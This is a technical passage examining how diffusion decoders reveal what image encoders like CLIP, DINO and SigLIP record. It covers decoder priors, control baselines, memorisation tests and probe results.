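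So CLIP's embedding still contained enough information to draw an apple, and the loss occurred when the classifier compared that embedding with the captions. The percentages make this look stranger than it is. CLIP models usually multiply cosine similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so a gap of 0.085 is enough to produce 99.98% against 0.02%. The embedding may therefore have matched both captions almost equally well.

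In the attack on the supervised ResNet-50, by contrast, both the classifier and the decoder switched to lions. Decoding an embedding can therefore help separate errors in the encoder from errors in whatever uses its output. The prior may complicate this, because a labelled apple is a more natural picture than many alternatives, but that alone would hardly explain why the decoder produced an apple at all.

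Ramesh and colleagues also generated variations of ordinary pictures. The variations of a surrealist painting kept its clock and style, and those of a logo kept its overlapping strokes and colour gradients, but shapes and orientations changed. The researchers interpreted the preserved features as recorded by CLIP and the changed ones as lost.

Ramesh and colleagues started their samples from noise derived from the original picture, unlike RCDM. They ran the decoder's deterministic sampler backwards to find the starting noise from which, given the CLIP embedding, it would reproduce the picture. They then sampled from that noise, adding fresh randomness along the way in an amount set by a parameter η. At η = 0 the sampler returns the original. They note that the starting noise holds all the residual information that CLIP does not record. At low η, some of that information may survive into the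 variations, and a clock could persist for that reason. RCDM avoids this problem by drawing fresh starting noise for every sample.

They also decoded embeddings shortened with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which embeddings vary most, keeping between 20 and 320 directions. With few directions, the decoder produced the right general kind of thing, such as food and perhaps a container, and with more it produced tomatoes and a bottle. They used the same random seed throughout, so each picture shows only one possible image for its embedding. If tomatoes first appear at 120 directions, a different seed might have produced them at 80.

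A shortened embedding also differs from the embedding of any real photograph, so the decoder has to extrapolate. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) went further from real photographs. It trained an RCDM on projector embeddings from MSN, a self-supervised encoder, and then gave the RCDM prototypes instead, which are vectors that MSN learns during training. The resulting pictures may fairly illustrate what a prototype stands for, but there is no original photograph to check them against.

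unCLIP's failures suggest some things that CLIP may not record. When Ramesh and colleagues encoded and decoded pictures containing two objects, the colours of the objects sometimes changed places, and in one case their relative size came out wrong. They suspect that CLIP records which objects and which colours are present without recording which colour belongs to which object. They make a similar suggestion about the spelling of words in pictures.

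The suggestion about colours is the more convincing of the two, because two large objects should still be recognisable when decoded at 64 by 64 pixels. Ramesh and colleagues blame that low resolution for missing detail in complex scenes, and it could also garble small lettering even if the embedding recorded every letter. For generation from captions, they add that the way their system splits up words obscures the spelling.

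### DINOv2 against CLIP

Newer comparisons between encoders have mostly measured how well a decoder can rebuild a picture, rather than how much its samples vary. *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) introduced MetamerGen, which generates scenes people may mistake for one they have just seen. It feeds Stable Diffusion DINOv2 patch tokens from a blurred copy of the whole picture, which stands in for peripheral vision, and from the few places where a person looked.

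To justify their choice of DINOv2, Raina and colleagues retrained the system with CLIP. With the blurred picture as the only input, DINOv2 gave a better Fréchet inception distance at every level of blur. Reducing the blur improved the DINOv2 results sharply but hardly changed the CLIP results. In one example, an aeroplane kept its size and position with DINOv2 but not with CLIP. Raina and colleagues conclude that CLIP's patch tokens record the general kind of scene but less of its finer structure.

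The conclusion is reasonable for patch tokens, since CLIP is trained to match whole pictures to their captions. But we can infer little from it about CLIP's summary vector, which unCLIP used. Raina and colleagues may also have trained the two versions for different lengths of time, since they report 100,000 steps for the CLIP version and 200,000 for their main model. Training the CLIP version longer might narrow the difference in how the two versions responded to blur, but seems unlikely to eliminate it.

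MetamerGen's pictures also differ from the originals even when the system receives all the DINOv2 tokens. Raina and colleagues attribute this to information lost by DINOv2 and to randomness in sampling. Compression may also contribute, because MetamerGen reduces 1,024 patch tokens to 32 before they reach Stable Diffusion. The representation autoencoders described earlier reconstruct pictures closely from the full set of DINOv2 tokens, so much of the missing detail was probably in the tokens and got lost on the way to the decoder.

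Publicly released CLIP and DINO models differ in their training data as well as their objective, which the decoder studies did not control for. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained both from scratch with the same architecture, data and settings, and compared them without a decoder. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP's embeddings captured more about object categories and text, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. Bordes and colleagues had taken their self-supervised encoders from a public collection, so a difference between their SimCLR and DINO samples might come from the training recipe as much as from the method.

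### SigLIP against SigLIP 2

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained the most carefully matched decoders, in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*. They compared SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different contrastive loss, with SigLIP 2, which adds the training objectives described earlier. For each encoder they trained a small transformer to rebuild photographs from the grid of patch tokens, using 115,000 COCO photographs and the same training settings. The two encoders produced grids of the same size at each of four resolutions.

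SigLIP 2 gave better reconstructions than SigLIP at all four resolutions, as measured by comparing a judge network's embeddings of each original and its reconstruction. SigLIP 2 was one of the judges, which might have biased the scores towards its own reconstructions, but CLIP as judge gave the same result. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to SigLIP 2's added training objectives. The training data are another possible cause, since SigLIP was trained on English captions and SigLIP 2 on a multilingual set.

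Their decoder returns a single picture per embedding, so it shows no variation at all. It does bear on variation indirectly. An ideal decoder trained on squared error returns the mean E[x|h], so its remaining error is

E‖x − E[x|h]‖² = Σᵢ E[Var(xᵢ|h)],

where xᵢ is the value of one pixel. This is the total variance that the embedding leaves in the pixels. It does not reveal whether that variance comes from the colour of a collar or the texture of a lawn, and the similarity scores that Allakhverdov and colleagues report are not the same quantity.

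They also scale every patch token to the same length before decoding, because unusually long tokens caused problems. The comparison therefore leaves out any information an encoder stores in token length.

Allakhverdov and colleagues ran the same procedure on DINOv2, several versions of CLIP and other encoders. Those results are harder to interpret because the encoders' inputs differ. SAM took 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images and produced 4,096 tokens, while the CLIP models took 224 by 224 pixel images and produced 196. Higher resolution improved reconstruction even within a single family of encoders, so an encoder may rank high because its token grid is larger.

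### Separate decoders

All these comparisons share a difficulty. Each encoder needs its own decoder, and the decoders make different errors. Let V be the variance of some attribute among exact samples from an embedding, averaged over photographs, and let e be the amount by which a particular decoder gets it wrong. The measured difference between encoders A and B is then

(V_A − V_B) + (e_A − e_B).

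Only the first bracket concerns the encoders, and without calibration tests the size of the second is unknown.

The reconstruction method can greatly affect how much information an embedding appears to contain. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed pictures from several encoders using a deep image prior, which adjusts the weights of an untrained network until its output has the desired embedding. With CLIP features, the results were unstable and often came out as a single flat colour. unCLIP recovered clocks, apples and logos from the embeddings of a different CLIP model, so the flat pictures are weak evidence that CLIP records almost nothing. When Bordes and colleagues compared a deep image prior with RCDM on the same ResNet-50 embeddings, RCDM's pictures were better and more informative.

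Using one decoder design for every encoder removes some of the differences, but embedding size can reintroduce them because the design compresses larger embeddings more. RCDM linearly reduces each embedding to 512 numbers. This discards at least 1,536 directions of a backbone embedding and at least 7,680 of a Barlow Twins projector embedding, but it need not discard any of a DINO projector embedding, which has only 256 numbers.

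Equal training time doesn't guarantee equally good decoders either. If one decoder learns to use position after 100,000 steps and another needs 500,000, stopping both at 100,000 would make the second encoder look more invariant to position. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* trains every RCDM for 300,000 iterations with default settings, which is good practice, but a fair comparison would wait until each decoder has stopped improving on held-out photographs.

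| Comparison | Decoder design | Decoder training | Embedding size | Shows variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised backbones (Bordes and colleagues) | Same | Same settings, length not stated | Same | Yes |
| Backbones against projectors (Bordes and colleagues) | Same | Same settings, length not stated | Different | Yes |
| DINOv2 against CLIP (Raina and colleagues) | Same apart from the encoder | Possibly 200,000 steps against 100,000 | Not stated for CLIP | Not measured |
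| SigLIP against SigLIP 2 (Allakhverdov and colleagues) | Same | Same settings and data | Same at each resolution | No |

Training several decoders for the same encoder, from different random starting weights, would show how much decoders differ because of chance in training. If two DINO decoders differ from each other as much as a DINO decoder differs from a SimCLR decoder, the comparison between DINO and SimCLR is not evidence that the encoders themselves differ. Repeated training would not reveal an error that all the decoders share, such as neglecting small objects. For a ResNet-50 backbone, it would mainly require the computing time to train a few more decoders.

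## Testing whether an attribute that stays fixed is encoded

The reading rule counts an attribute as encoded when every sample from an embedding shows it, but the decoder's prior can produce the same agreement even if the embedding doesn't encode the attribute. Drawing more samples or using a better decoder doesn't remove this problem.

### Why samples can agree by themselves

Suppose an encoder records that a photograph shows a golf ball and nothing about what surrounds the ball. Suppose also that 95% of golf-ball photographs in the training data show grass. A perfect decoder then draws grass in 95% of its samples, and the chance that 16 independent samples all show it is

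0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44.

So 44% of the time, an analyst who draws 16 samples sees grass in every one and concludes that the encoder recorded it.

As in the fruit example, the decoder models p(x|h) correctly, and the only error is in how its samples are interpreted. The decoder would pass both the re-encoding check and the calibration check.

The 16 samples are still weak evidence. If the encoder records grass, all 16 would show it, which makes this result about 2.3 times as likely as it would be if the encoder ignored grass. An analyst who started with even odds would end at a 69% probability that the encoder records it. Drawing 59 samples would help, since all of them would show grass only 5% of the time if the encoder ignored it. But if 99.9% of golf-ball photographs showed grass, even a thousand samples from an encoder that ignored it would all show grass 37% of the time.

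In this example, the attribute stays fixed because it usually accompanies something the embedding does encode. An attribute may also stay fixed because it hardly varies in the decoder's training data, as with the decoder trained only on faces.

The decoder may also be reproducing a training photograph that includes grass. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) reports that the share of memorised images among one diffusion model's outputs rose from 7.7% to 52.9% between its 60k and 260k training checkpoints. Guidance can also make images without grass rarer. If it cut the share of golf balls without grass from 5% to 1%, the chance that 16 samples all show grass would be 85%.

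An analyst can turn guidance off and search the training set for near-copies. Even a perfect decoder would produce attributes that are common across all images or that accompany something the embedding encodes, so detecting those attributes requires a control.

### Choosing a baseline

The table shows how often a perfect decoder would draw grass under several controls, assuming that 20% of all training photographs show grass.

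| What the analyst samples from | Encoder ignores the surroundings | Encoder records the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a ball on grass | 95% | 100% |
| No embedding | 20% | 20% |
| The average embedding of golf-ball photographs | 95% | Probably close to 100% |
| A photograph of a ball on sand | 95% | 0% |
| A ball on grass, with a decoder trained on as many balls off grass as on it | 50% | 100% |

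Samples generated without an embedding show how common an attribute is in general. If nearly all of them have it, finding it in every sample from one embedding is little evidence that the embedding encodes it. Bordes and colleagues generated pictures of roughly this kind by adding slight noise to the embeddings of random training photographs and decoding the results. They used these pictures to measure image quality, but not as a baseline for judging which attributes an embedding encodes.

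This baseline is misleading for the golf ball. The share of samples with grass rises from 20% to 95% when the decoder receives the embedding, but the ball accounts for the whole rise, so the rise is not evidence that the encoder recorded grass.

A similar problem arises with language models, which may complete a sentence correctly because they memorised it or because its ending is common. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) divides the probability of the ending, given the opening, by how common the ending is overall. The score correlated at 0.71 with a test that requires training several models. The same division gives grass a high score, 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, but only because of the ball.

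The baseline therefore has to keep the ball and let the surroundings vary. Averaging the embeddings of many golf-ball photographs could do this, and Bordes and colleagues decoded such an average for golden retrievers. But if the encoder records grass, 95% of the averaged embeddings carry that information, and the average will probably decode to grass as well. The decoder may also have to extrapolate, as it did with the shortened CLIP embeddings.

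A better test is to draw two samples from each of many golf-ball photographs and calculate the score R from the earlier section within that class. If the embedding does not encode the surroundings, two samples from one photograph differ in whether they show grass 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. Samples from two different golf-ball photographs differ equally often, so R is 0. If the embedding does encode the surroundings, samples from one photograph never differ in this way, and R is 1. With 32 photographs, if the surroundings are not encoded, there is only a 4% chance that both samples match for every photograph.

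### Breaking the usual pairing

A photograph of a golf ball on sand is a more efficient test. If the encoder ignores the surroundings, a sample from this photograph lacks grass only 5% of the time, and three samples all lack it one time in 8,000. One sample without grass from this photograph is therefore about as informative as 59 samples that all show grass from a photograph of a ball on grass.

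Real photographs are preferable to edited ones, because pasting a ball onto sand can leave odd edges and shadows that may change the embedding. A class of 1,000 golf-ball photographs should contain about 50 without grass.

If the samples show sand, the embedding responds to something that differs between the two scenes, possibly only colour. An image of a ball on green carpet would help test this. If samples from that image's embedding show grass, the encoder probably records the colour green but not which material is green. The altered photographs in the earlier tests of SimCLR and DINO serve the same purpose, since a greyscale copy separates an object from its usual colour.

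If the samples generated from the embedding of the photograph of the ball on sand show grass, re-encoding them can help show whether the encoder doesn't encode the surroundings or the decoder just doesn't use that information. If the samples' embeddings nearly match the photograph's, the encoder barely distinguishes the two scenes.

An analyst can also break the pairing in the decoder's training data while leaving the encoder frozen. If half of the golf balls in that data lie on grass and half elsewhere, and the encoder ignores the surroundings, the chance that all 16 samples show grass is only 1 in 65,536.

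Balanced data are hard to get. Of 1,000 golf-ball photographs, only 50 lack grass, so a balanced set would contain only 100. Repeating each of the 50 photographs 19 times keeps the rest of the data but encourages the decoder to memorise them. Balancing also removes only the pairing the analyst thought of. For instance, grass may still accompany bright sunlight, which the encoder may record. A decoder initialised from an older one may also keep the old proportions, so the analyst should check that it is calibrated on balanced photographs.

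### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have studied this problem in detail because several of their methods use diffusion models to reconstruct what a person saw. These methods predict embeddings from functional MRI recordings of brain activity, then turn the predicted embeddings into pictures.

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the pictures depend on the recordings. For a baseline, they replaced the recordings with random numbers, retrained the part of the system that reads them, and generated pictures as usual. Both image methods they tested scored well on this baseline because the generators had learned so much about what photographs look like.

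They also compressed the recordings from about 14,000 voxels in the visual areas to 50 numbers. One method, BrainDiffuser, kept 75% to 100% of its original score, depending on the similarity measure. Because the baseline was high, these percentages may exaggerate how much the 50 numbers contributed. For an image encoder, an analyst could build the same baseline by shuffling the embeddings among the training photographs and training a decoder on the mismatched pairs.

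*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested BrainDiffuser and another method that had both worked well on a dataset with similar pictures in its training and test sets. On a second dataset, designed to avoid such overlap, their reconstructions still looked realistic but matched the originals much less well. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic scenes. An older method reconstructed the same shapes faithfully, so the recordings evidently contained the information needed.

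Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the newer methods may mostly assign a recording to a familiar category and generate the rest with the diffusion model. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, describes the extreme case, in which the output becomes the typical picture of a category but can still score well on common similarity measures. An embedding decoder that always drew a typical golf ball on grass would likewise resemble 95% of the originals in this respect.

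Realism doesn't help to detect the problem, because the diffusion prior makes genuine and spurious reconstructions look equally realistic (*Phantom Evidence*, 2026). Selecting pictures makes the problem even harder to detect. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the recordings so that they no longer corresponded to the pictures people had seen, generated five images for each, and kept the best match. The results still looked convincing. The paper on one of the original methods had used the same selection procedure. Anyone who publishes samples from an embedding should therefore show all of them or choose at random.

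### A second encoder that never saw the photograph

An encoder may have memorised a photograph it was trained on, so that the embedding of one part of the photograph carries information about another part. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with pairs of encoders, only one of which had been trained on the photograph.

In their opening example, they gave an encoder a crop from one of its training photographs that showed only water. The image they recovered from the embedding showed a black swan, which was in the photograph but outside the crop. The encoder might have learned that water often appears with water birds, or it might have memorised that this particular water appeared with this swan. An encoder not trained on the photograph could have learned only the general association.

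The experiment had five steps:

1. Meehan and colleagues trained one encoder on a set of ImageNet photographs, A, and another on a set B, using the same method. The two sets had none of the tested photographs in common. They kept a third set of 500,000 labelled photographs, X, out of both encoders' training.
2. From each test photograph in A, they cut the largest crop that did not overlap with any box marking an object.
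3. Encoder A embedded the crop and every photograph in X. The 100 photographs in X nearest to the crop then voted on the class of the missing object.
4. They repeated the vote with encoder B.
5. They swapped the roles of A and B and averaged the results.

If both encoders' votes are right, ordinary correlation is enough to identify the object. If only encoder A's vote is right, the photograph counts as memorised. Cases where only encoder B's vote is right should happen only by chance, so their frequency indicates the amount of noise.

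For VICReg encoders trained on 300,000 photographs for 1,000 epochs, more than 15% of the photographs counted as memorised and less than 5% showed the reverse outcome, so Meehan and colleagues conclude that the encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training photographs in this sense. The encoder that had seen the photographs was right almost 95% of the time on the 1% of crops where its vote was most decisive.

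The "déjà vu score" is the difference between the two encoders' accuracy, each measured on the 20% of crops where its vote was most decisive. The score exceeded 30 percentage points for VICReg and Barlow Twins and was 14.5 for DINO, 10.0 for SimCLR and 8.9 for an encoder trained on labels. VICReg's score rose from under 10 to over 30 between 250 and 1,000 epochs. The gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training and test photographs barely grew over that period, so this common check for overfitting would not have detected the memorisation. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs had almost no effect on the score.

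Meehan and colleagues computed the scores from the votes and used RCDM to illustrate the results. They averaged the backbone embeddings of the five photographs in X nearest to the crop and gave this average to an RCDM trained on X. A generated picture of a black swan therefore reflects what those five neighbours had in common. Its finer details may come from the neighbours or from the decoder's prior, so they aren't reliable evidence of what the encoder memorised.

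Photographs of dams show the difference between correlation and memorisation. When a crop included part of a concrete structure, both SimCLR encoders placed it near other dams. When a crop from another photograph showed only water, the encoder that had trained on the photograph still placed it near dams, while the other placed it near things like sea turtles and submarines. VICReg encoders placed background crops from badger photographs near badgers of the right species, European or American, although ImageNet has only one label for both. The researchers picked the badger examples by hand from the most confident cases, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

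These scores are for projector outputs. When Meehan and colleagues used the backbone's output instead, the difference between the two encoders almost vanished for VICReg but stayed similar for SimCLR. The VICReg result doesn't mean that the backbone's output lacks the memorised information, since a projector cannot add any.

For the golf ball, a second encoder can rule out memorisation but not the ordinary correlation between golf balls and grass. If the samples show grass only with the encoder trained on the photograph, memorisation is the likely reason, provided the two decoders are equally good. If they show grass with both encoders, the encoders may record grass, or the decoders may be adding it because of the ball. Using photographs that neither the encoder nor the decoder saw in training avoids the memorisation problem.

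### Later tests of memorisation

A second encoder is impractical when the first is a released model trained on all the available data. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the second encoder with a classifier that predicts the missing object directly from the background. One version was a ResNet-50 trained on 300,000 background crops, and a simpler one used a list of the things detected in each crop. With the ResNet-50, the scores for VICReg and Barlow Twins were similar to those from the two-encoder test.

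The released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO memorised less than versions trained on 300,000 photographs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the released versions' larger training set explains this. However, Meehan and colleagues saw almost no effect of training set size between 100,000 and 500,000 photographs, so differences in training settings may also have contributed.

The averages are more reliable than the results for single photographs. Different reference models agreed for only about 40% of photographs on whether correlation was enough to identify the object. A test of whether an encoder memorised a particular photograph should therefore use several reference models.

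Under Kokhlikyan and colleagues' formal definition, an object is memorised if some predictor can identify it from the encoder and the background, but a different object is most likely given that background. Taken literally, this definition allows a predictor that always outputs "black swan" to meet the first condition for every photograph of a black swan. The definition is therefore useful only if the researcher fixes the predictor in advance, as both studies did.

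*Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) extended the test to CLIP models by predicting the objects in a training image from its caption. It found significant memorisation even in a model trained on 50 million image-caption pairs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP models trained on 40 million and about 15 million pairs. They measured gaps of 0.06 to 0.07 in precision and recall when predicting ten objects.

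*Captured by Captions* (2025) criticises the CLIP test for considering only objects and ignoring spatial relationships and visual patterns. The test also requires a public dataset similar to the training data, which may not exist. Diffusion samples could help with the first problem because they show layout and texture, but someone would have to score those attributes and compare them with a reference. The results for VICReg and CLIP don't establish how much newer encoders such as DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 memorise.

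### Is a predictable attribute encoded?

One could reply that the golf-ball embedding does encode grass in a sense, because anyone who has the embedding can predict grass and be right 95% of the time. By the definition of mutual information, this is correct. Let c be whether the photograph shows a golf ball, which the embedding h determines, and let a be whether it shows grass. Then

I(h; a) = I(c; a) + I(h; a|c).

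The first term is the information about grass that comes from knowing whether there is a ball, and the second is what the embedding adds to that. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show golf balls, and 20% of the rest show grass. The uncertainty about grass is then 0.98 bits, and knowing whether there is a ball removes 0.48 bits of it. If the encoder records only the ball, the second term is zero. The reply concerns the total, but an analyst who wants to know whether the encoder records grass in golf-ball photographs needs the second term.

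The total is enough for predicting grass in photographs from the same collection. It also matters for privacy when someone shares an embedding of their own photograph, because a correct guess can reveal something private even if it rests on a correlation. But only memorisation counts as a leak of a training photograph, because an outsider could make the same guess with an encoder that was not trained on the photograph.

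The correlation between golf balls and grass is not enough to find the exceptions. A search for golf balls that are not on grass would do no better than chance, because the embeddings of golf balls on grass and on sand don't differ in any way that indicates the surroundings. A probe would label every golf ball as on grass, including the ones on sand. The correlation also doesn't mean that replacing the grass with sand would change the embedding.

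Predictions based on the correlation also fail when the collection changes. Suppose the encoder stays the same, but only 30% of the golf balls in a new collection lie on grass. A probe trained on the old collection will be wrong about 70% of them, and the old decoder will still draw grass in 95% of its samples.

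## Testing whether an attribute that varies was discarded

If a dog faces left in some samples and right in others, the encoder may have discarded the direction it faces, or the decoder may have failed to use it. The samples look the same in both cases, and a decoder that misses the direction can still pass a calibration test, so the analyst has to look for the direction in the embedding by other means. If any method recovers it from the embeddings of new photographs, the encoder did not discard it. One method's failure proves little, because another might succeed. Evidence that the direction is missing has to come from natural-looking pictures of dogs facing both ways that have practically the same embedding.

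### How decoders lose information

Suppose a decoder uses only part of the information in the embedding, written T(h), but makes no other errors. Its samples then follow p(x|T(h)) instead of p(x|h). For any attribute a,

E[Var(a|T(h))] ≥ E[Var(a|h)],

for the same reason that projector samples vary at least as much as backbone samples. The score R that the analyst calculates from these samples can therefore be too low but not too high. If R is 0.9 for the dog's direction, the embedding predicts the direction well. If R is 0.1, the embedding may still determine the direction completely.

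Too little training is the simplest cause. An analyst can check for it by saving the decoder at several points in training and calculating R at each. If R for the dog's direction is 0.2 after 100,000 steps, 0.4 after 200,000 and 0.5 after 400,000, the decoder is still learning to use the direction, so it is too early to conclude that the encoder discarded it. A flat curve would not prove that it did, because a decoder that is too small may stop improving before it has used everything in the embedding. Training a larger decoder would test for this.

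The decoder also learns slowly from small signals. Suppose one number in the embedding is +s when the dog faces left and −s when it faces right, while the other numbers are around 1 in size. The decoder's first layer multiplies this number by a weight w, so its effect on the rest of the network has size e = ws. The gradient for w is s times the gradient for e, so plain gradient descent changes e at a rate proportional to s². If s is 0.01, the decoder learns to use this number 10,000 times more slowly than if s were 1. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Neukirch and colleagues used for FeatInv, partly compensate for small gradients and reduce the factor to about 100.

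Rescaling the embedding removes this obstacle. If A is an invertible matrix, then Af(x) = Ah exactly when f(x) = h, so h and Ah have the same level set and p(x|h) = p(x|Ah). An exact decoder would produce the same variety of samples from either. The analyst can train another decoder on embeddings rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. If dogs face both ways in samples from h but only one way in samples from Ah, the decoder trained on h failed to use information that h contains. Rescaling also magnifies rounding errors in directions with almost no variance, so it is best to leave those directions out.

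A narrow input layer can permanently discard information. RCDM's reduction to 512 numbers may lose little information from CLIP's summary vectors, which compress well, but DINOv2's patch tokens are much harder to compress. In the preliminary study *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026) found that capturing 95% of the tokens' variance takes 594 of 768 dimensions, whereas 21 of 588 are enough for patches of raw pixels. A linear layer with 512 outputs would therefore lose more than 5% of the tokens' variance. DINOv2's summary vector may be easier to compress.

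Information can also be present in a form that is hard for the decoder to learn to use. Suppose two numbers u and v each equal +1 or −1 at random, and the dog faces left whenever they have the same sign. Neither number alone predicts the direction, and no weighted sum of them correlates with it. The decoder has to learn to multiply them, and training does little to make it use either number until it has begun to do so.

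Some diffusion models rely on only a small part of their condition. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, examined six transformers that generate ImageNet pictures from class labels. Each model adds a learned vector for the class to a vector for the time step. The sums for different classes had average cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99, and in most models only 10 to 20 of the 1,152 numbers were large. In one model, zeroing the 762 smallest numbers raised the Fréchet inception distance only from 7.2 to 9.2, while zeroing the eight largest raised it to 524.

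Part of the similarity is unsurprising, since all classes share the same time-step vector. A label for one of 1,000 classes also contains only about 10 bits, far less than an embedding, so the other numbers may have been unnecessary. But the finding suggests that in decoders that add the embedding to the time-step vector, such as unCLIP's, differences between embeddings may also be small compared with the part that all inputs share. The Fréchet distance would hardly change if a decoder lost a detail like the colour of a collar.

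### The Cityscapes test

The Cityscapes experiment by Bordes and colleagues, described earlier, shows how to tell a decoder's failures from an encoder's. Given embeddings from the same DINO encoder, a decoder trained on ImageNet reconstructed segmentation masks poorly, while a new decoder trained on masks reconstructed them almost exactly. The poor reconstructions therefore came mostly from the ImageNet decoder, but an analyst with only that decoder could have concluded that DINO discards the layout of a mask.

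The comparison is by eye, and some of the improvement probably comes from the new decoder's prior. Segmentation masks use a small set of fixed colours, and the road is nearly always at the bottom, so the embedding only has to distinguish one street from another. Bordes and colleagues also don't specify whether the decoder had trained on the masks they show. Cityscapes has only a few thousand finely labelled images, so a decoder could memorise many of their masks and use the embedding only to identify which one to output, even if the embedding contained no usable description of the layout. Near-exact reconstructions of held-out masks would rule out memorisation.

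If the masks were new to the decoder, the result is hard to reconcile with the finding that samples from DINO's backbone ignored vertical shifts. Averaging over the grid should remove most information about position, yet the new decoder put roads and cars in the right places. *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) describes how information about position could survive. Convolutional networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, so the same object produces different features near an edge than in the middle. An average over all positions can therefore retain some information about where things are, especially large ones. The paper studied a different network, but ResNet-50 also pads with zeros. DINO's apparent invariance to vertical shifts may thus be partly a failure of the ImageNet decoder.

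A similar but milder failure occurred with DINOv2. When Calvo-González and Fleuret used a decoder trained on ImageNet to reconstruct frames from PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the shapes and positions were right but the colours were wrong. They attribute this to the difference between simulated images and photographs, which is plausible because the same decoder reproduces the colours of ImageNet photographs accurately. But they did not train a decoder on PushT frames, so the cause may instead be that DINOv2 encodes the colours of such frames poorly.

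They also recall that researchers once considered it impractical to turn self-supervised features back into pixels, because training with colour changes was thought to remove the necessary information. The representation autoencoders described earlier disproved this for ImageNet photographs.

### FeatInv's results with averaged features

Neukirch and colleagues trained two decoders for each of three classifiers, one on the whole grid of features and one on the grid's average. The top-5 match in the table is the share of samples for which the classifier's five most likely classes included the class it ranked first for the original photograph.

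| Encoder | Decoder input | Median cosine similarity | Top-5 match | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grid | 0.40 | 87% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Average | 0.09 | 47% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Grid | 0.61 | 94% | 7.1 |
| ConvNeXt | Average | 0.18 | 42% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Grid | 0.57 | 95% | 11.6 |
| SwinV2 | Average | 0.14 | 47% | 36.2 |

They conclude that samples from averaged features are unreliable for investigating a model's structure. That is right for these decoders, but an exact decoder would reach a 100% top-5 match from the average, because the classifiers use only the average.

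FeatInv's samples from averaged ResNet-50 features received the same top class as the original only 22% of the time. RCDM also works from averaged features and did much better. For a supervised ResNet-50, the original was the nearest of 50,000 photographs to at least 38% of RCDM's samples. Picking out one photograph among 50,000 should be harder than matching one class among 1,000, so FeatInv's decoder probably misses a lot of the information in the average.

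The published scores are still not directly comparable. FeatInv's cosine similarity compares the features at each grid position, even when the decoder received only their average. A decoder that reproduced the average exactly could therefore score badly by drawing the same dog in another part of the picture. RCDM's ranks compare averaged vectors, which such a decoder would match, but they also depend on how far apart the other photographs' vectors are. RCDM's best ranks were also for self-supervised encoders, while FeatInv's tests include only classifiers.

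The decoders also differ in training, guidance and how they take in the vector, as described earlier. Neukirch and colleagues also resized the 256-pixel samples to fit classifiers that take between 224 and 384 pixels, which may have changed the features slightly. A fair comparison would give both decoders the averaged vector of the same ResNet-50, turn guidance off, and measure the distance between averaged vectors.

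The two studies' results also conflict on colour. FeatInv reproduced the originals' colours and textures much less accurately from the ResNet-50 grid than from the ConvNeXt and SwinV2 grids, and Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the encoders. But RCDM's samples from the averaged vector of a supervised ResNet-50 followed changes in the background colours. The average is computed from the grid, so the grid must contain at least as much colour information. Unless the two ResNet-50s differ considerably, some of FeatInv's colour errors come from its decoder.

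### An encoder with random weights

Bordes and colleagues also trained an RCDM on the embeddings of a ResNet-50 with random weights. They show its samples for the photograph of the Earth beside samples from a supervised ResNet-50 and from DINO. They report no scores for this decoder and draw no conclusions from its samples.

An untrained encoder is a useful control because it has not learned to ignore anything. Its embedding may still lack information because of the architecture, mainly the averaging over the grid. Any variation in the samples beyond what this missing information explains must come from the decoder. Deep networks with random weights tend to give different pictures nearly parallel embeddings, so the information is in small differences that the decoder learns slowly. If samples from DINO vary less than samples from the untrained network, training may have made the information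 easier to use without adding any.

A probe makes the control more informative. If a probe recovers the dog's direction from the random embedding with 95% accuracy, but the dogs in the samples still face both ways at random, then this decoder design can miss information that a probe reads easily. In that case, variation in the samples is poor evidence that a trained encoder discarded the direction.

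An analyst could measure the size of this blind spot by adding a known signal to a trained encoder's embedding. The analyst appends one number to h, +s for dogs facing left and −s for dogs facing right, and trains a decoder for each of s = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Suppose the samples show the correct direction at 1 and 0.1 but not at 0.01. If the direction varies in samples from the original embedding, that embedding probably contains no simple signal for direction as large as 0.1, but it may contain one of size 0.01.

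### Probes on SimCLR's two outputs

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, tested its backbone and projector without a decoder by training small multilayer networks as probes to detect which transformation was applied to a picture.

| Task | Chance | Backbone | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
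| Rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered (reduced to edges) | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

For the last three tasks, they added the transformation in question to the augmentations used in training the encoder.

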